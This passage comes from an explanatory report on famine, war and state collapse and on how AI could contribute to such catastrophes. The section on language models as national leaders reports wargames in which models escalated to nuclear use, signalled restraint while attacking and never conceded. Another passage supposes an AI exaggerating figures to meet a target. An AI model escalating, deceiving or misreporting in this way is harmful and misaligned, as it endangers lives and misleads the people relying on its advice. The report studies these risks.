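The two counties together grow 263.5 units, well above the 200 they need, yet both go hungry, and the fertile one suffers more.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32–43% of the famine deaths, so more than half had other causes. An earlier study by Kung and Chen attributed about 16% of the deaths to politically radical officials. False reports made the quotas worse, but even honest figures would have been out of date, because the government often took more than a year to measure a harvest.

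In 1981 Sen praised China for apparently ending starvation through guaranteed work and social security, but the Great Leap Forward famine shows how dangerous it can be to depend on a single provider. Once the state had banned private stores and markets, villagers had almost no legal way to get food except their commune's ration.

### Drought and withheld relief, 1876–79

In the late 1870s the rains failed in India, northern China and north-eastern Brazil. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019) links the Indian drought of 1877 to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall across much of the world. Common estimates for the three countries add up to 16 to 31 million famine deaths, or 1–2% of humanity.

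In India the colonial government had recently shown that it could prevent famine deaths. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873–74, the official Sir Richard Temple imported rice from Burma and very few people died, but critics attacked him for spending too much. In 1877 the government sent him to Madras, where he cut the ration for men on relief works to a pound of grain a day and a little money. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to interfere with the grain trade, and merchants kept exporting grain while people starved.

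Later droughts support the view that a failure of the rains need not cause a famine. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* uses estimates of past soil moisture to identify India's major droughts. Five of the country's six major famines in that period came with drought, and the exception was Bengal in 1943. But five major droughts did not lead to famine, three of them after independence in 1947. Mongabay-India's *most famines in south india under british rule due to minor rainfall* (2021) reports that researchers judged the 2016–18 drought in southern India to be worse than the one behind the Madras famine. The 2016–18 drought caused a water crisis in Chennai (formerly Madras) but no mass starvation.

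More generous relief might not have prevented most of the deaths in the 1870s. *Epidemics* argues that the government's success or failure in providing food was only indirectly related to the death toll, because most of the victims died of disease. But relief that reaches villages early can keep people from leaving home, so it probably slows the spread of disease as well as reducing hunger.

### Why no famine has killed a tenth of humanity

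Harvests fail in particular places, and even the droughts of the 1870s spared most of the world's farmland. A region with a good crop can sell food to one with a bad crop. Stored grain carries people through part of a bad year, and some of the hungry can move. In the 1840s, hunger and disease killed about a million of Ireland's 8.5 million people, which was more than a tenth of the Irish but less than a thousandth of humanity. At least another million emigrated.

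A famine could kill a tenth of humanity only if harvests, stocks and trade failed together across several continents, or if governments cut off billions of people from food. A nuclear winter might cause failures on that scale, but no drought in history has come close to doing so.

Great famines became much rarer in the second half of the twentieth century. Our World in Data lists better health and less poverty among the reasons. Politics probably mattered too. Sen argues that famines are unlikely in democracies because voters and newspapers pressure governments to act. Ó Gráda cites Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian states with more newspaper readers and more accountable politicians responded better to disasters. He also notes that Bengal had newspapers and elected politicians during its 1943 famine, but wartime censorship limited what the press could report.

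The decline has partly reversed. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which the United Nations and aid agencies use to monitor hunger, identified famine in Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025. In both places, war had cut people off from food that was plentiful elsewhere.

### Losing the systems behind modern food

AI could cause a food shortage by contributing to the failure of the systems that produce and deliver food. Modern farms depend on fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and pumped water, all of which require electricity to supply. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how crop yields would change if electricity grids failed around the world and stayed down.

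The study covered wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. Its statistical model, fitted to data on small areas of farmland across the world, relates yields to climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, pesticides and nitrogen. The study then reduced the inputs in two stages. In the first year, farmers would still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but their powered irrigation pumps would stop. After that, they would run out of all these supplies and rely on animals for pulling power and manure.

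| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The most industrialised farms would lose the most, up to 75% of their yield in parts of Central Europe, while Africa would lose about a quarter on average. But countries whose farms did fairly well could still run short of food if they relied on imports. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, estimate that most countries would lose between a quarter and half of their food imports.

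The yield estimates are uncertain. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seed supplies, crop varieties or whether farmers would know how to work without machines, and they think the real losses would probably be larger. The model also shows rice yields rising by more than 10% without pesticides, which suggests problems in the data. But people would adapt. A commentator in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* points out that farm households respond to economic incentives, and high food prices would be a strong incentive to plant more.

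Losing half the harvest would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity. The world's food supply averages about 2,900 calories per person per day. A 48% cut would leave about 1,500, not counting the corn and soybeans that people could eat instead of feeding to animals. Meng and colleagues think people need more than that for heavy work, but much less to survive. The death toll would therefore depend heavily on how the food was distributed. Rural China had more than 1,500 calories per person per day in 1960, and tens of millions of people still died.

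Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport would keep working, so that farmers could get supplies and food could reach people. World food reserves typically last four to seven months, but without transport, cities would run short long before the next harvest, even with grain in storage elsewhere. If electronic payments failed, people with money in the bank might be unable to buy food that was still on sale, an entitlement failure on top of the shortage.

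### How AI could cause such a failure

Moersdorf and colleagues consider four causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, an extreme pandemic and coordinated cyberattacks. AI is most directly relevant to cyberattacks, because it can help people find weaknesses in software. It could also make accidents larger. If many power companies used the same AI model to run their grids, one fault could affect all of them. Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for systems that fail together because they share a component, design or model.

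To cause a global famine, a cyberattack or fault would have to do lasting physical damage in many countries, or keep recurring faster than people could make repairs. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on power systems have so far been limited in scope, and they assume in their estimates that the power stays off for more than a year. Solar storms and nuclear explosions could keep it off that long by destroying large transformers, which take one to two years to replace. A software failure may leave the equipment intact, in which case engineers could often restore power in days or weeks.

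An emergency in October 2026 tested how well people could respond to flaws in widely shared software. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites installed the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

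By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The emergency showed that a flaw in one component can expose a large part of the internet at once, that AI can help defenders find such a flaw, and that organisations can respond within days. It is weaker evidence about food, because a power station or a port cannot go offline for an evening as harmlessly as a website can, and operators of industrial equipment often find it harder to install updates quickly.

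### Decisions based on false reports

China's government made decisions about food for hundreds of millions of people using figures that few dared to challenge. AI could recreate parts of that situation. If many governments and grain companies used the same model to forecast harvests, they might all export too much or store too little in the same year. An AI system rewarded for meeting a production target could also learn to exaggerate, much as Chinese officials did. This argument from analogy does not show that existing food systems are close to such a failure.

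AI could just as easily make such mistakes less likely. Analysts can already use satellite images and weather data to estimate a crop before harvest, while Mao's government often waited more than a year for reliable figures. Where governments allow markets to operate, rising prices are also a sign that food is scarce. A bad forecast is much less dangerous if buyers, farmers and journalists can check it against other evidence.

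Better information would not have been enough to prevent the famine in Bengal. Some officials were predicting it by March 1943, and Amery directly urged the war cabinet to ship grain. H.S. Suhrawardy, the provincial food minister, later said he had avoided talking about a shortage because doing so would have increased panic and hoarding. Governments can have accurate forecasts and still suppress them or give priority to something else.

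The danger would be greatest if one AI system both estimated the harvest and distributed the food, and people had no other supply. Automation could also make it harder for people to survive by breaking the rules. In China, some villagers survived by secretly eating unripe crops from the fields, and the authorities sometimes ignored this. A system that enforced every quota exactly would have left them with less to eat.

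### When labour loses its value

Sen's theory also implies that AI could cause hunger without reducing the food supply. Most people without land or savings depend on selling their labour. If AI systems could do their work for less than the cost of living, they might find no work, or only work that paid too little to buy food. The owners of the AI systems could meanwhile become much richer. If they used more land and grain to produce meat or fuel, food prices would rise for everyone else.

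In Bengal, a day's wage lost about three-quarters of its buying power in a year and a half. If food prices stayed the same, wages would have to fall by three-quarters to do comparable damage. Workers in rich countries could lose that much and still afford a basic diet, though perhaps not their rent. People who already spend most of their income on food could lose much less before going hungry. AI might also make food cheaper by lowering the cost of growing and transporting it, which would offset some of the loss.

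Unemployment alone has not caused famines in rich countries. Sen attributes this to social security rather than to high average incomes. He thought that without social security, unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 would have caused widespread starvation and possibly famine. If AI made an economy more productive, its government could afford more generous benefits, so long as it could tax the gains. Poorer countries might lose export jobs to AI while most of the profits went abroad, leaving their governments with less money to help the unemployed.

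For this to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, billions of people would have to lose their incomes and any public support, and be unable to grow food or trade with each other. Wages would probably have to collapse in many countries within a few years, and governments would have to fail to respond, or choose not to because they no longer depended on their citizens' work and taxes.

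## War and mass killing, from armies to nuclear weapons and AI

Hunger and disease have often killed more people in wars than weapons have. An army that lives off the land takes farmers' grain and animals, and people who flee from it leave their fields untended. Refugees and soldiers then crowd together, and infections spread among people who are already underfed.

### How armies killed

The Mongols occupied much of Hungary for about a year in 1241–42. Laszlovszky and colleagues conclude from written accounts that some of the victims died in battles, sieges and massacres, and that many others died while fleeing or in the famine that the occupation caused. No surviving record shows how many died in each way.

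When the Mongols invaded Hungary, they did the most damage where they had plenty of time and people could not escape. The Great Hungarian Plain had few places to hide. Peasants from 70 villages gathered at a settlement called Pereg, but the Mongols filled in its moat and took it after a week. Simon of Saint-Quentin, a friar sent as an envoy to the Mongols, described how they blocked the way to mountains and forests and ambushed refugees. West of the Danube, Hungarian troops defended the river crossings for ten months, until the river froze, and people could flee to dense woods in the south-west.

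The Taiping war of 1850–64 was a civil war between China's ruling Qing dynasty and a religious movement led by Hong Xiuquan, a schoolteacher who had become a Christian. Xu and Yang's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* reports that the two sides shared control of some areas and that others changed hands frequently. Each change could bring another hungry army. Historians generally think famine and disease killed far more people than the fighting, but nobody counted the deaths by cause.

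Even the total is very uncertain. Xu and Yang cite the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 70 million, more than three times the figure in the table of past events above. That would be between 5% and 6% of humanity over 14 years. They also compared Chinese prefectures the Taiping had ruled with prefectures the war had not reached. Soon after the war, the population of the Taiping prefectures was 36–40% smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap includes the dead, people who had fled and children who were never born.

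The Second World War is much better documented. Common estimates put the death toll at 70–85 million, including 21–25 million soldiers and 19–28 million civilians who died of hunger or disease. Most of the rest were civilians who died in bombing, massacres and camps. Hunger and disease therefore caused roughly a quarter to a third of the deaths, even in a war with modern weapons.

Starvation was often hard to distinguish from massacre. Germany besieged Leningrad for more than two years, and some 800,000 civilians died there, mostly of hunger. About 3 million Soviet prisoners of war also died in German captivity, many because their captors deliberately underfed them. In Bengal, wartime priorities kept grain from reaching people, though nobody set out to starve them.

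### The old limit on deliberate killing

Before nuclear weapons, a ruler who wanted to kill a great many people needed large numbers of others to do the killing or help with it. They needed food, transport and weapons, and the killing took time, during which victims could hide, flee or fight back. To kill 830 million people in five years, the killers would have to average about 455,000 deaths a day. Even the fastest genocides came nowhere near that rate:

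| | Deaths | Duration | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust at its fastest, August–October 1942 | about 1.5 million | about 100 days | 15,000 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000–800,000 | about 100 days | 5,000–8,000 |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 45 months | 1,100–1,500 |
| A tenth of humanity today | 830 million | 5 years | 455,000 |

The Holocaust figure is based on work by the mathematical biologist Lewi Stone, who used records of deportation trains. At that rate, killing a tenth of humanity would take about 150 years.

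The Rwandan genocide killed around a tenth of the country's population of about 7 million in little more than three months. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge government killed between a fifth and a quarter of the population in less than four years, through executions, forced labour, hunger and untreated disease. Deliberate killing can therefore wipe out a tenth of a country very quickly, but in both cases the killers could reach only the people on their side of the border or the front line.

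The number of people needed to carry out a genocide has varied widely. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda, or one for every two to five victims. If that ratio held everywhere, killing a tenth of humanity would take at least 180 million participants. The Nazi death camps in occupied Poland had far smaller staffs, often a few dozen Germans and about a hundred guards at each camp. But they depended on police who emptied the ghettos, railway workers who ran the trains, and an army that had conquered the territory. The killing slowed after October 1942 largely because few Jews in the region were still alive.

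Better organisation could thus greatly reduce the number of direct killers, but it did much less to reduce the number of people who had to cooperate. Any of them could refuse to help, cause delays or warn the victims.

### What nuclear weapons changed

On one night in March 1945, about 280 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. Five months later, a single bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people died by the end of the year. Missiles can now deliver nuclear weapons without aircraft flying over the target. A small number of people can start a war that kills hundreds of millions within hours, without conquering territory first.

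These weapons still depend on a chain of people who interpret warnings, pass on orders and carry them out. But the chain is short, its members never meet the victims, and they don't have to keep killing for months as the participants in a genocide do.

The explosions in a nuclear war would probably kill less than a tenth of humanity. Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 study is the main source for estimates of famine after a nuclear war, assume that 4,400 weapons used on cities would kill 360 million people directly, or about 4% of the world's present population. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, gives a rough comparison of the causes of death. Explosions could kill hundreds of millions, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times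 as many as the explosions.

### From soot to failed harvests

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, explains how nuclear explosions could lead to hunger. The heat and blast would start fires in cities. With enough fuel and favourable weather, many fires could merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries smoke high into the atmosphere.

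Rain and contact with the ground remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has no rain, so smoke can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher. Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose this way, spread around the world and lasted for months. Those fires are good evidence for the mechanism, but they sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest war that Xia and colleagues considered would produce 250 times as much.

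Less sunlight would reach the ground, so the land would cool within weeks, and rainfall would change soon afterwards. Crops would grow more slowly and might not ripen before the season ended. Farmers at high northern latitudes would suffer most, because their growing seasons are already short.

The hot soot would also help destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reviews earlier simulations, in which a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot destroyed 20–25% of the world's ozone, and a war that produced 150 million tonnes destroyed up to about 75%. Thick smoke would block some of the extra ultraviolet light at first, but less as the air cleared. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues found in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater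 Ozone Depletion* (2026) that a small war in the tropics could damage ozone more than a large one farther from the equator.

### How many people could starve

Xia and colleagues combined three models. A climate model calculated how each of six amounts of soot, released in a one-week war in May, would change sunlight, temperature and rain. A crop model used these results to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model used them to estimate catches at sea. The team assumed that other crops would decline as much as these four. They then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

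The table shows a middle case, in which people eat half of the grain that would normally feed animals. It also assumes that all international trade in food stops and that, within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 calories a day and the rest receive nothing.

| War | Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Share of the 6.7 billion people studied |
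|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250, larger | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250, larger still | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States and allies–Russia | 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

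If the death toll rises in a straight line between the first two rows, it reaches a tenth of the people studied at about 12 million tonnes of soot. No other present-day cause has a modelled death toll so far above a tenth of humanity.

In the full-scale war, the average temperature over farmland would fall by up to 14.8°C, and the crops in the model would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. By the second year, the world would have about 650 calories of food per person per day. Meng and colleagues, in their study of China's famine, estimated that people needed 804 to stay alive, so enormous numbers of people would die even if the food were shared equally.

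After a regional war, the toll would depend much more on who got the food. If people everywhere shared it equally, ate all the crops normally fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row would therefore result from both a shortage and a failure to share, much as in the famines of the last chapter. Many of the victims would live far from the war. In the same scenario, available food would fall by 18% in India, but by 79% in the United States and 82% in China, because those countries are farther north.

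The assumption about trade has a large effect. Xia and colleagues calculate that even with normal harvests, countries relying only on their own food could support just 94.8% of the people in the study, leaving about 350 million without food. In a small nuclear war, a government's decision to keep exporting could save more lives than any change in farming. But countries often restrict exports when food is scarce, and some of the worst losses in the study are in big exporters such as Russia and the United States.

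The estimates could be too high because the models leave out ways people might adapt, such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses, or eating seaweed and other foods that need little light. Xia and colleagues point out, though, that farmers would have very little time to adapt before the second year. The models also leave out radioactive contamination, ultraviolet damage to crops, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could make the estimates too low.

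### The dispute over soot

All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of such a war. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, predicted a global nuclear winter, while Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted a much smaller effect. The groups disagreed about how much soot burning cities would produce and what kind of fire would follow an explosion.

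Critics objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation never became a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues accepted this, but replied that firestorms were unlikely in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They added that their simulation had converted all the fuel into soot, so their soot estimate should be an upper bound. The Los Alamos team had also modelled the smoke plumes as dry. Later simulations showed why this matters: when water vapour in a rising plume condenses, it releases heat and lifts the smoke higher, often into the stratosphere. This objection is serious, but it supports the case for nuclear winter only if firestorms form.

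Some sceptics think the usual soot estimates are far too high. *Nuclear winter scepticism*, an online discussion, is about an argument that an influential 2008 estimate by Toon and colleagues was about 191 times too high. That figure is the product of six corrections, the largest of them 8.5. Because the corrections are multiplied, making each a third smaller would reduce the total from 191 to 17. One commenter proposes 150 as a better summary of the same inputs, but also disputes several of them.

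Even if the estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot from a full-scale nuclear war were ten times too high, the remaining 15 million tonnes would still leave about 13% of people without food, by Xia and colleagues' method. If the estimate were 191 times too high, less than a million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, and the cooling would be too weak to cause a famine on this scale.

The National Academies reviewed the research but did no modelling and did not decide which group was right. Their review found that scientists know little about how much material in modern cities would burn or how well firefighters could work after an attack. It called the removal of rising soot by rain "a major unknown". It noted that some earlier studies assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot were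 reduced in proportion to the number of warheads, the 150 million tonnes in the largest scenario would become about 68 million, still more than in any of the India–Pakistan wars.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) argues that the dispute has followed institutional lines since the 1980s. University and civilian scientists have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have stressed the uncertainties. Ross criticizes the laboratories, which benefit from a policy that relies on nuclear weapons, but accepts that some criticism of the civilian studies is fair. A scientist's employer can be a reason to check an argument carefully, but it cannot settle factual questions such as how concrete burns. Ross reports that both sides agree the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere.

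A United Nations scientific panel expects to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first study of the subject since 1988. The panel was still updating the assessment in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), an introduction to papers from a June workshop.

Evidence against nuclear winter is only partly reassuring about famine, because a nuclear war could cause widespread hunger even without soot blocking sunlight. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices sharply and make water and power systems fail far from the explosions. Moersdorf and colleagues' estimates for a world without electricity give some idea of how harvests would then decline.

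### Language models as national leaders

AI could influence the decisions that lead to nuclear war. Researchers have tested this by having language models, the systems behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment from 2024 by Rivera and colleagues, who tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight AI agents acted as countries with different identities and histories for 14 simulated days. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes including nuclear weapons. They also tended to build up arms, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. The researchers found no pattern that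 predicted when a model would escalate.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed experiment. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance and a threat to a government's survival.

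On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action at the same time. A model could signal restraint while attacking. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was notified.

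| Model | Made nuclear threats or displays | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the 14 times a model played a side. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and strategic strikes are aimed at the enemy's homeland. The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse.

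In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had identified a gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions, but still predicted that it would not use nuclear weapons.

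No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 available actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

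### Why a game may not predict real use

Payne's models had only the information the game gave them, and nobody would die if they chose war. Every game also had a winner, and a model facing a deadline had little reason to accept defeat. A real president who loses a territorial dispute can still negotiate again later. The models also played the leader, whereas governments are more likely to use AI to sort intelligence or compare options.

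Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but he had no people play the same game, so it is hard to tell the models' tendencies from the effect of the rules. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

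Payne ran only 21 games, so small differences between the models mean little. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effects of other features of the scenarios that had them. He also ran every game in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether using another language, such as Japanese, can make models more restrained through the cultural associations in their training data. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. If the wording or language of a question changes a model's advice, a government cannot assume that a model that was cautious in one test will be cautious in a crisis.

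Developers train these models to be helpful and to avoid harm, yet in the experiments, when given a competitive role, the models readily threatened and used nuclear weapons. This is better evidence that such training can't be relied on to prevent escalation than it is for any particular forecast. A few trials without time pressure are also not enough to test a model, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed completely when time was short, as it often is in real nuclear crises.

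### Early warning and human control

In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer watching the screen, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He had time to doubt the computer and the authority to report his doubt. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles, according to the World Economic Forum (2018).

AI could make such mistakes rarer by comparing data from many sensors. But most alarms would probably still be false, because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000 each year, and a system gives a false alarm once every ten years, a false alarm is 1,000 times as likely as a real one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, they would still be 100 times as likely as real ones. Yet officers who had never seen the system fail might trust it more than Petrov trusted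 his.

AI can also influence a decision long before anyone considers launching a weapon. A system that summarises intelligence may leave out a reason for doubt, or present an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack. It may work so fast that leaders feel they have to keep up. Payne cites the scholar James Johnson, who argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that deterrence depends on.

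The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, not treaties, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether they are kept. A promise about the final decision does little to limit AI's role in the advice that leads to it, though the American commitment of 2022 also covers actions critical to informing the president.

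Governments may see an advantage in giving up some control over nuclear weapons. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automation could make a nuclear threat more credible because people would be less able to back down. That would also make it harder to stop after a false alarm.

Nobel laureates and other scientists warned at a Vatican meeting in July 2026 that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Both could be right, because even if no AI system had the power to order a launch, a president could order one based on an AI system's mistaken assessment.

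### Weapons that need no willing soldiers

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI now helps find targets and present them to commanders. He expects a shift over the next several decades towards swarms of drones operating together in the air, on land and at sea.

Autonomous weapons could weaken a long-standing limit on mass killing, which is the need for many participants. The organisers of the genocides in Rwanda and occupied Europe had to recruit, persuade or force very large numbers of people to take part. Some refused, and others hid victims or helped them escape. A machine would refuse on moral grounds only if its developers had designed it to, and a small group that controlled enough machines would need far fewer accomplices. This could also make coups easier.

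Drones would still need factories, fuel, repairs and replacement parts, and people still do much of that work. The attackers would also have to reach victims in many countries, whose governments would fight back. To kill a tenth of humanity in five years, they would have to kill 30 times as many people a day as the Nazis did in the worst months of the Holocaust, and continue for 18 times as long. That seems implausible unless one group already dominated much of the world, or AI also ran the factories and supply lines. Judging by the share of people killed in Cambodia, a government that turned autonomous weapons on its own population would face fewer obstacles.

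### Whether AI is likely to cause a major war

*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, by four researchers at RAND, considers six possible routes to war. If AI gave one country a large military or economic advantage, its leaders might see an opportunity to attack. A rival that feared falling behind might attack first. AI could also make aggression seem less risky by putting fewer soldiers in danger, or cause so much economic upheaval that leaders looked for a foreign enemy. Finally, a military AI system could take an action nobody intended, or AI could give leaders bad advice that led them to miscalculate.

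They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders have usually tried to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear weapons make an attack on a nuclear power extremely dangerous. International institutions, human oversight and ways of communicating in a crisis also help prevent war. An advantage in AI would not remove the danger of retaliation unless it made a country confident that it could destroy or block nearly all of its enemy's weapons.

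Nuclear powers have been through many crises since 1945 without a nuclear war, which gives this argument some support. But the record is short and includes close calls such as the one in 1983. Some of the restraints also depend on conditions that AI could change. Deterrence works only if leaders understand what the other side can do and is likely to do, and human oversight works only if people have the time and information to disagree with a machine. The strongest reason for concern is that AI would not have to supply new weapons, because the United States and Russia already have about 11,000 nuclear warheads between them. One badly misjudged crisis could be enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

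## State collapse, and what AI could do to states

A state collapses when its government can no longer tax, keep order or deliver relief across its territory. Most of the deaths that follow come from hunger, disease and violence that the government used to limit. Officials store grain, organise repairs to dykes and canals, isolate the sick, and keep the roads safe enough for merchants to carry food. When they stop, a drought that would otherwise have caused only hardship can cause a famine.

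### What counts as a collapse

*State crisis theory* (Hartley, 2023) reviews five schools of research on state collapse. They broadly agree that a state is a political apparatus with coercive power over the people of a territory. The archaeologists Norman Yoffee and George Cowgill stress that this apparatus collapses, rather than the society or civilisation around it. Joseph Tainter distinguishes collapse from defeat by a stronger rival, which gives a state new rulers. In a general collapse, no competitor is strong enough to take over.

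Hartley reserves "collapse" for cases with extensive depopulation, a loss of state function or even a loss of culture. But if depopulation is part of the definition, collapses will look deadly whether or not the loss of government killed anyone. The narrower definition used here doesn't depend on how many people died.

Some states have broken up without any fall in population. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, part of a large database of world history, describes how the Monte Albán state in southern Mexico gave way to 15 to 20 smaller polities by about 1000 CE. They often fought one another, yet the valley's population grew to its highest level up to that time. In China, the regent Wang Mang had one emperor poisoned and took the throne in 9 CE. This was a change of ruler, and Seshat's researchers recorded neither a collapse nor a population decline in the two decades leading up to it.

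An abandoned city is also poor evidence of mass death. People seem to have left Cahokia, a large settlement near present-day St Louis, for the surrounding countryside. After the Tiwanaku state fell in the Andes, its people moved to places with better farmland.

### When relief stops working

China's Mongol government, the Yuan dynasty, tried hard to protect its subjects before it fell in 1368. In the early fourteenth century the climate swung between droughts and floods, and famines became frequent. *The Chinggisid Crisis of the mid-fourteenth century* (Biran and Landa, 2024) reports that the government spent 20–30% of its budget on relief. This spending helped empty the treasury and led to severe inflation. In the 1350s officials sent relief in paper money that had lost its value by the time it arrived.

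Biran and Landa think the main cause of the wider Mongol crisis was political, because rulers had to keep the support of nomadic elites who increasingly competed for power. Natural disasters made that support harder to keep. The relief effort also shows how a government can lose the ability to help while it still wants to. Its officials could still deliver money to a starving district, but the money no longer bought food.

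### The fall of the Ming

The Ming dynasty, which replaced the Yuan, fell in much the same way three centuries later. Drought and famine struck the north-west in the late 1620s. The court also needed money to fight the Manchus in the north-east, so it raised taxes and cut the courier service. Li Zicheng, who had worked for that service, became a rebel leader. Hungry peasants and unpaid soldiers joined the revolt. As the court lost districts, it had less money to pay the troops defending the others.

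One of the worst droughts in centuries hit northern China around 1640, when many public granaries were already in decay. Epidemics followed and reached Beijing in 1643. During Li's siege of Kaifeng in 1642, the armies cut the dykes of the Yellow River. Most of the city's several hundred thousand people died of hunger, disease or drowning.

Li took Beijing in April 1644, and the emperor hanged himself. Within weeks the Manchus, who had proclaimed their own Qing dynasty in 1636, drove Li out with the help of a Ming general and made Beijing their capital. But fighting in the south went on until 1662, and parts of the country had no effective government for years.

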